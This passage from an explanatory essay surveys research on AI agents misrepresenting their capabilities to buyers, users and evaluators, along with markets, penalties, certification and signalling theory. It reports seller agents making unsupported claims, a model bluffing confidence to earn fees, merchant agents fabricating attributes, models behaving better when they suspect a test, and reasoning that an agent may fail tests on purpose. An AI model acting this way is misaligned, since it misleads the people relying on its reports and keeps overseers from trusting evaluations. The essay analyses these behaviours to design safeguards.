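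This looks like gaming by the agents. The sellers had their tool's real output in the prompt, but about half of the fields that the Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers claimed were not in it. Their claims also changed with their instructions. In shorter reruns on Amazon, adding one sentence that told them to claim only what the tool returns cut these unsupported claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per description, and buyers' success rose from 41% to 94%. Telling them instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected raised unsupported claims to 5.4 and lowered success to 30%.

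The incentive alone doesn't explain the result, because the other four models had the same incentive and mostly added fields that did appear in their output records. The study also can't establish whether the sellers meant to mislead or just imitated descriptions that sold well.

### Warnings and better information

Tang and colleagues did not test whether a warning would have helped the buyers, but *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested warnings on a related problem. Five models chose between a tool with a neutral description and one with a sales-heavy description written for the experiment. A warning that some tools were commercial partners reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the promoted tool by 12 percentage points, but changed the other four models' choices by at most 3 points. A "Sponsored" label reduced the rate by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. These tests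 were exploratory and used products for which sales language was already known to have a large effect.

Wang's warning was about advertising, so one about false claims might work better. But it could hardly have helped buyers in the worst Toolflation markets, where all the descriptions listed the same fields and even a buyer who distrusted every one of them had no basis for choosing.

In a preregistered test, Wang moved numeric limits, such as the maximum number of recipients for an email, into separate fields and removed the sales text. In 88% of trials, GPT-5.4-nano then picked the tool that could do the task, compared with 49% when the limits were part of the prose and the weaker tool's description included praise. A seller could still enter a false limit in a field. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that the platform, which can observe the tools running, publish its own record of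 what each one returns.

### Penalties for false claims

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated merchant agents that wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product attributes at rates of 63–80%, even when told to be honest. The merchants saw only some of a product's true attributes, so an invented one may have been a guess rather than a deliberate lie. A platform that can't check sellers' claims may still be able to penalise them when customers complain.

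The platform in this simulation gives each merchant a reputation r between 0 and 1. After each round it lowers the reputation by

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of customers who complain, τ is a complaint rate that the platform forgives because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, and c sets the overall severity. The researchers set τ to about 0.075 and λ to about 3.6. A merchant with complaints from 5% of customers therefore loses nothing. At a complaint rate of 20%, a merchant with the highest reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest. The difference makes up for customers' tendency to check a trusted seller's claims less and so complain less often.

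The penalty protected buyers by sending fewer of them to low-rated merchants. To make the merchants themselves more honest, Yang and colleagues used a short note after each fall in a merchant's rating to prompt it to reconsider what might have caused the fall. Merchants then fabricated much less, while those whose reputation could not fall went on fabricating. This second group never received the note, but a test using a placebo note with the same timing showed that the extra reflection alone didn't explain the difference. These models therefore responded to incentives when they had some help noticing them.

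Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that unchecked claims will also drive out reliable agents. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 model of a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so pay only for average quality. Sellers of good products then leave, which lowers the average and drives out more sellers. Similarly, an agent developer who pays for careful testing would gain nothing if a careless rival could publish the same description.

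Mittal proposes that agents publish a success rate with supporting evidence and an expiry date. Buyers could check the rate by setting a task whose answer they already know, or by relying on an outside tester whose tests others can rerun. Each agent would also have a record of past results, and a change in its underlying model would invalidate the old evidence. The checks work if maintaining a false claim costs an unreliable agent more than the claim earns.

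Mittal reports no test of these checks with real agents. In a simulation that assumed success rates of 92% for reliable agents and 55% for unreliable ones, the market's success rate fell to 55% within a few rounds without checks. If five agents with that success rate each completed one step of a task in sequence, the final result would be correct only 5% of the time. With checks that penalized each false claim by 1.5 times its gain, the market's success rate stayed near 92%. The simulation illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it, because the simulated agents were set to choose whichever option had the highest payoff.

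In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested claims backed by a deposit, with GPT-4o as both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality product sold as high-quality. In some markets, sellers could also attach a warrant, an $8 deposit that they would lose if a buyer paid $1 to challenge a claim and the claim proved false. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating under a warrant earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which exceeds the $4 from honesty only if p is below a quarter.

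Adding warrants to ordinary customer ratings reduced counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and both sellers and buyers ended up better off. However, Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times, and the difference was much smaller when sellers could exchange messages and faced a price war. Counterfeit sales then averaged 9.8 without warrants and 8.0 with them.

### Stated confidence

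*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. In the main experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. Users who do the task themselves always succeed but spend effort worth 0.5, while delegating costs a fee of 0.1, so delegation is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent has an 85% chance on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones. It knows whether a task is easy or hard, and reports either high or low confidence.

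The game has two rounds. At the start, the user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often tasks are easy for it. The user has to delegate a task to learn whether the agent would have succeeded at it. The agent has to weigh the fee it can earn now against the damage a failure would do to its reputation in the next round.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium when the report affects the agent's income. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail too. The agent could then give a high report on a hard task and earn a fee without harming its reputation.

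gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played the agent in 4,000 trials that varied its reputation and how much the next round mattered. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. Overconfidence from training can't explain its bluffs on the hard tasks, because the prompt stated the true chance of success each time.

But the prompt also instructed the model to maximise its income, called it "strategic" and stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows what one model does when it has a motive and permission to mislead, not how often models mislead users by default. The result also depends on the prompt's wording, and another version led to bluffs on 86% of hard tasks.

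Users can't fully protect themselves by expecting the agent to bluff. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and the user knows how often the agent bluffs. When the agent reports high confidence, the task is easy 64% of the time and the agent succeeds just under 60% of the time. That is slightly too low to justify delegating, so the user does every task alone, even though the agent could have done half of them well.

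Arghal and colleagues calculated that, across all the reputations in their experiment, bluffing destroyed 68% of the value an honest agent would have had for a user who took reports at face value. A user who knew the agent's reporting rule and responded optimally could recover 29% of that loss. No user could recover the other 71%, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to tell easy tasks from hard ones. The unrecoverable share was 59% when the agent had a 10% chance of being honest and 95% when it had a 90% chance.

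In another experiment, the same model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82%, but it answered only 73% correctly. The game's incentives can't have caused this gap of about 10 percentage points, which more likely comes from training. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 19 points. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On average, it was 29 points higher for correct answers outside the game, but only 14 points higher inside it. Some of the increase in the gap may not be exaggeration, because the gap would also grow if the longer prompt made the model's answers less accurate.

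### Test scores

The best-documented gaming of test scores is by developers. The website Chatbot Arena (now Arena) ranks language models by asking visitors to compare anonymous answers from two of them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 and Amazon tested 7 between January and March 2025, according to The Decoder.

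Reporting only the best score among 27 versions inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest of 27 random errors is on average about two standard deviations above zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates the gain at 56 points on Arena's rating scale, enough to raise the expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to 58%. A better-designed evaluation could reduce the gain to 32 points.

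Companies with many models on the site also receive more data from it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on real users' questions may make a model genuinely better at answering them, but the higher score doesn't show that it has improved at anything else. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.)

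Meta's Llama 4 entry on the site also differed from the model Meta released. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. People at Meta made all of these decisions, and there is no sign that the model did anything to influence its own score.

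LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. Votes cast after the best version has been picked are indeed free of the selection bias, so they gradually dilute the lucky earlier votes. By April 2026, Arena's policy was to mark an unreleased model's score as preliminary. The developer also has to promise public access within two weeks and keep the model available to the site for at least 30 days.

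Outsiders can still ask how much hidden testing a published lead would withstand. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) compared neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of 394 leads, 391 were too small to rule out chance even if nobody had tested versions in private. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.64 for a single model. But if that model was the best of 27 versions tested in private, the threshold could be as high as 2.9. The threshold is lower if the versions tend to make the same mistakes, because the developer then has fewer independent chances of a lucky score. On the stricter of Yang and Chen's calculations, the lead holds up only if the versions' scores have a correlation of at least 0.85, which outsiders can't check.

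Developers can also tune a system to a benchmark's public tasks, or train on them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each dataset in a benchmark as a voter in an election, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to rank first.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, show that public tasks can be very misleading. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 25 public games, using software that its developer had refined on those games. Its best score on the semi-private games with the standard software was 30%. Tuning doesn't account for the whole difference, because the software and the test rules also differed. The developer reported that leaked source code had produced an earlier perfect run, which didn't count. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81% on the semi-private games, so they are not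 out of reach for current models.

### Models that say they are being tested

A model could game a test by behaving better when it recognises one. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. OpenAI likewise reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

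A model can recognise a test without gaming it, since it may notice that a scenario looks artificial and still act as it would have anyway. The newer models' lower attack rate could mean that they are less willing to attack anyone, or that they hold back only when they suspect a test. To tell these apart, an evaluator could compare how the same model acts in closely matched scenarios that it does and doesn't take for tests. Both findings concern how models behave, so they are not evidence that a model has misrepresented its abilities.

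## Which results carry over to AI agents judging each other's capabilities?

The theory's main results assume that faking a feature takes effort or resources, that the assessor knows roughly how much, that candidates are about equally good at faking, that the assessor can keep to a published rule, and that every candidate wants to look strong. The results hold wherever these conditions are met, whether or not the candidates are human. But experiments with AI agents have tested few of the conditions directly, so much of the case for applying the results to them is inference.

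### When claims are almost free

An AI agent can claim 99% accuracy as easily as 60%, whereas a student who wants a higher test score has to study or pay for coaching. Mittal notes that the common protocols for connecting agents specify how to call a tool and what kind of answer to expect, but have no field for how often the answer is right.

In the running example, raising the cutoff works only up to the maximum score. If that maximum is 1, the assessor can keep out everyone below 0.5 only if candidates will add at most 0.5 to their scores, so inflation has to cost at least 2 per unit.

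| Cost of inflation per unit | Best cutoff | Lowest true score that gets in | Candidates wrongly accepted | Average spending per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 1 | No useful cutoff | 0 | 50% | 0.50 with a cutoff of 1 |

When the cost of lying is 1.25, even a cutoff at the top of the scale lets in three unqualified candidates for every five qualified ones. At a cost of 1 or less, everyone can show a perfect score, so the score can't distinguish between candidates. The total effort wasted on lying is greatest when the cost is 1. As the cost falls further, the total falls towards zero, because the same lie takes less effort and nobody needs to lie by more than before.

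Real agents don't always exploit this freedom. In the tool markets that Tang and colleagues ran, four of the five seller models mostly added claims that their tools' output supported. But a buyer who counts on this is trusting the sellers to be honest, which strategic classification doesn't assume.

The theory becomes useful again when the evidence is hard to fake, such as a work sample with a checkable result or an audited record of past jobs. If agents can prove their true scores without spending effort or money, the assessor may not need a cutoff. Suppose the assessor gives every candidate who offers no proof the average score of that group. When nobody offers proof, the average is 0.5, so everyone above 0.5 gains by offering it. The average of those who remain falls to 0.25, everyone above 0.25 then offers proof, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. *Multi-Agent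 Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could make more use of it, because code, interpretability tools and cryptography may give them new ways to prove facts about themselves.

### Unknown costs and hidden instructions

Few assessors will know what it costs an agent to fake a work record or tune itself to a test, and the cost may fall as models improve. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that with any error in the assumed relative costs of changing different features, a linear rule that would make no mistakes under those assumptions can, in the worst case, do no better than guessing.

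A similar problem can arise with a single score. A cutoff of 0.75 is right if inflating a score costs 4 per unit. If it costs 3.9 instead, unqualified candidates with true scores as low as about 0.494 get in. When scores are evenly spread, this wrongly admits only 0.6% of all candidates. But if every unqualified candidate had a true score of 0.495, all of them would get in. Agents built on the same few models might have abilities that cluster like this, though that is a guess.

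Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the rule that does best under the least favourable cost in a plausible range. If inflation costs between 3 and 5 per unit in the running example, a cutoff of about 0.77 keeps the error rate at or below 6.7%. If the range extends down to 1, no cutoff can guarantee an error rate below 50%. Their method is for an assessor that gets only one attempt. A marketplace for agents could instead vary the rewards for different claims at random and measure the response, as the Kenyan experiment did with phone use.

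Even an assessor that knows how hard gaming is on average loses information if gaming ability varies and is hidden. This condition seems likely to hold for AI agents. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, changing the instructions could make the same model exaggerate much less or even more. A buyer that knows which model it is dealing with still doesn't know how much to discount the model's claims, because it can't see the instructions.

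*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that share a set of rules from agents that meet on the open internet. Under shared rules, the organisations involved can require each other to disclose how their agents work. On the open internet, nobody can require this, and disclosures are rarely verifiable. Reid and colleagues also warn against inferring trustworthiness from good behaviour, which an adversary can easily fake for a while.

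### Keeping to a rule

AI agents may be better than people at committing to a rule, because an operator can write the rule into software and leave the software to apply it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses agents as commitment devices, but warns that the same ability makes threats more credible and mistaken promises harder to undo. Commitment also works only if candidates believe the assessor runs the published code.

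Competition is another obstacle, since a buyer that deliberately underuses its data does worse than rivals that don't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could intervene. This suggests an agent marketplace could do something similar by giving all buyers the same combined score and withholding the features behind it. However, the lack of commitment may not matter much, since it raised the assessor's loss only slightly in the main example of hidden gaming ability. Claims that take almost no effort to make are a much bigger problem.

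### Hiring a subcontractor

An agent that hires another for a single job doesn't need to judge the other's ability if it can judge the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent delegate a task only when it can check the outcome precisely, and otherwise divide the task into smaller parts until each has a suitable check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The contract would specify the checks, and penalties would apply automatically.

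Paying only for work that passes a check can keep weak agents from bidding, without anyone assessing their capabilities beforehand. Suppose a job pays 1 if the work passes, and attempting it costs 0.3 in computing. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.6 on average, while one that succeeds 20% of the time loses 0.1. The weak agent therefore has no reason to bid, whatever it could claim about itself. But if the check misses half of all bad work, the weak agent gets paid 60% of the time and earns 0.3 on average.

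Checking also adds overhead, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* acknowledges that this may exceed the value of the work for short, simple tasks. Skipping the checks is riskier when subcontractors hire subcontractors, because each extra step can introduce an error.

For work that is hard to check, a buyer may have to rely on reputation. Reid and colleagues point out that this requires persistent identities, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. One agent could also create many identities and have them praise each other. Even if an agent has earned its reputation honestly, losing future work worth 10 to it won't deter it from cheating on a job where cheating gains it 15. Reid and colleagues use the term "last-mile betrayal" for an agent building trust over many small deals and breaking it when the stakes are highest.

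### Certifying an agent

A certifier resembles the assessor in the theory more closely than a buyer does, because it applies one published standard to many candidates and can gather data on how they respond. The advice to give easily faked features less weight should therefore carry over, provided the certifier can estimate which features those are.

The certifier can also test software far more often than an employer could test a person. Suppose qualified agents complete 90% of realistic tasks, unqualified ones complete 70%, and the certifier can check every result.

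| Test | Qualified agents that pass | Unqualified agents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, at most 1 failure | 74% | 15% |
| 50 tasks, at most 9 failures | 98% | 4% |

Few job applicants would complete 50 trial assignments, but an agent may do so in an afternoon. Estimating the agent's ability from the results assumes that the tasks resemble real work, that the results are independent of each other, and that the agent doesn't perform differently when it recognises a test.

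A certificate also loses its value if the developer later replaces the model. Mittal proposes cancelling the certificate in that case, but somebody has to notice the change first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given answer, which could help detect a replacement.

The certifier itself might be dishonest. Mittal suggests that it put up a deposit and lose it if a rerun of its tests shows inflated results. A developer and a certifier could still profit from colluding until buyers noticed the failures. A rerun also doesn't reveal whether the certifier chose tasks that suited the agent. When a test is too expensive to repeat, buyers have to trust the certifier's word.

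An agent that performs well in isolation may not perform well with other agents. Reid and colleagues therefore propose joint tests in a shared environment. They note that no organisation can run a realistic version alone, because it can't accurately simulate agents whose design it doesn't know.

### Rivals before a bargain or a fight

When rivals assess each other, neither can set the rules. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) studies states that can either divide something or fight over it. In one example, two states are dividing $100. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses $20 in costs. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would accept any split that gives each at least $30. But if both are certain they would win, each demands at least $80, and no split can satisfy both.

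We can add signal jamming to this example by having each side inflate the strength it displays and discount the strength its rival displays. Suppose rivals A and B both have a true strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A side's chance of winning is 50% plus half the difference between its strength and its rival's. Each side knows its own strength, sees what its rival displays, and subtracts from that the 0.2 it expects the rival to have added. The last column shows how much of the $100 is left once both sides get the minimum they would accept.

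| What the rivals display | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both add 0.2 | 50% | 50% | $40 |
| A adds 0.4, B adds 0.2 | 50% | 40% | $50 |
| A is honest, B adds 0.2 | 50% | 60% | $30 |
| Both are honest | 60% | 60% | $20 |
| Both hide 0.2 of their strength | 70% | 70% | $0 |

When A and B each exaggerate exactly as much as the other expects, the exaggeration is wasteful but misleads nobody. If A exaggerates more than B expects, B becomes too pessimistic and would accept as little as $20. B loses money, but a fight becomes less likely.

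If A is honest, B still discounts A's display as if A had inflated it, and becomes overconfident. If both are honest but neither expects honesty, they have less room for agreement than if both had exaggerated. With fighting costs of only $5 each, both would demand at least $55, so they couldn't agree. An AI developer that trains its agent to be honest may therefore also need a way to prove the agent's honesty. This is an inference from the example, and no experiment cited here has tested it on AI agents.

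The table assumes that both sides trust their own estimates. Fearon points out that rational rivals would doubt their own estimates, since each knows the other has private information. Both could gain by sharing this information, but each also has a reason to lie about it to get a better deal.

Announcements alone don't solve this. In Fearon's model, one side can announce how willing it is to fight before the other decides how much to demand. If a particular announcement led to a smaller demand, the first side would make it regardless of how willing it was to fight. The announcement therefore reveals nothing and, in general, the risk of war stays the same. To be informative, a signal has to be something a weaker side might be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, but mobilising can itself make war more likely. Fearon allows one exception, when rivals meet often enough in similar situations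 to build a reputation.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that general advances in AI may not solve such failures, because they come from the parties' incentives.

### Rivals that gain by looking weak

Looking strong brings a better deal, but looking weak can give the advantage of surprise in a fight. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) uses this tradeoff to explain China's behaviour in Korea in 1950. American commanders took the lack of visible preparations as a sign that China would not intervene in force. In late November they estimated that they faced about 70,000 Chinese troops, but China had secretly moved more than 300,000 into the country. The secrecy gave China a large military advantage, but it also kept China's threats from deterring the American advance.

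In Slantchev's model, one side demands a share of what is at stake. Its opponent can accept, or refuse and fight, and can arm itself further before fighting. Suppose the stake is 100, fighting costs each side 10, and arming further costs the opponent 15. If the opponent arms further, a strong side's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50%, and a weak side's falls from 30% to 25%. The opponent starts out believing there is a 60% chance that it faces a strong side.

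Slantchev's formulas then give an equilibrium in which a weak side demands 60 and gets it. A strong side demands 75 a little over half the time, which reveals its strength, and the opponent prepares and fights in 43% of those cases. Otherwise, the strong side also demands 60. Either demand gets it 60 on average. An opponent that sees a demand of 60 still has a 40% chance of facing a strong side, so a side that doesn't risk a fight by demanding 75 isn't necessarily weak.

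If an AI agent expects restrictions or harder work after a high score, it has a reason to fail the test deliberately, and cutoffs that correct for inflated scores don't correct for this. Passing a task that is hard to fake shows that the agent can do it, but an agent that fails may be able to do it too. The unravelling argument also fails, because a strong agent may prefer not to reveal its abilities.

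The ability to prove strength can even hurt those who have it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender that may be strong or weak and an AI that can prove which. When the defender is strong, the AI benefits from proving it because the attacker then stays away, so the attacker can infer from silence that the defender is weak. Suppose an attacker that doesn't know the defender's type makes a minor attack, which causes a loss of 1, while one that knows the defender is weak makes a major attack, which causes a loss of 4. If both types of defender are equally common, the AI raises the average loss from 1 to 2. The defender would do better if the AI could commit to revealing nothing, but that promise isn't credible because the AI would want to break it whenever the defender is strong.

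### Readable code and repeatable agents

Programs can in principle read each other's code before they interact. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) recounts a 2004 result that such programs can cooperate fully even in a game they play only once. Early versions of this approach work only if the programs' code matches exactly, so even a harmless difference could presumably prevent cooperation. Later work relaxed this requirement in theory. In experiments where language-model agents could see each other's programs, researchers found both cooperation and deception.

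*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical. For modern AI agents, the code would also reveal little about how well the agent performs, because most of its ability lies in the numerical weights of a neural network rather than in the surrounding code. A rival is unlikely to hand over its weights, because that would give away the capability in dispute.

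An assessor can judge an agent by running it, without understanding how it works. With access to a copy, the assessor can try it in many situations and reset it each time, which no employer can do with a job applicant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports theoretical results in which such simulation reduces losses from mistrust, but notes that researchers had yet to study it with strategic agents in the real world. Access is again the obstacle among rivals, but a neutral tester could run both agents and publish only whether each meets an agreed standard. Reid and colleagues describe a similar approach for other claims, in which an agent uses cryptography to prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance.

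An assessor may also know its counterpart's underlying model, or run on the same one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that agents derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about each other. If both also had similar instructions, that could help an assessor estimate how much its counterpart overstates its capabilities. But Mittal warns that agents with the same training data often fail on the same inputs, so asking several of them to check a claim adds less evidence than the same number of independent checks would. In open environments, according to Reid and colleagues, an organisation can't verify which models its counterparts use, so it may not know whether the agents that approve a claim are independent.
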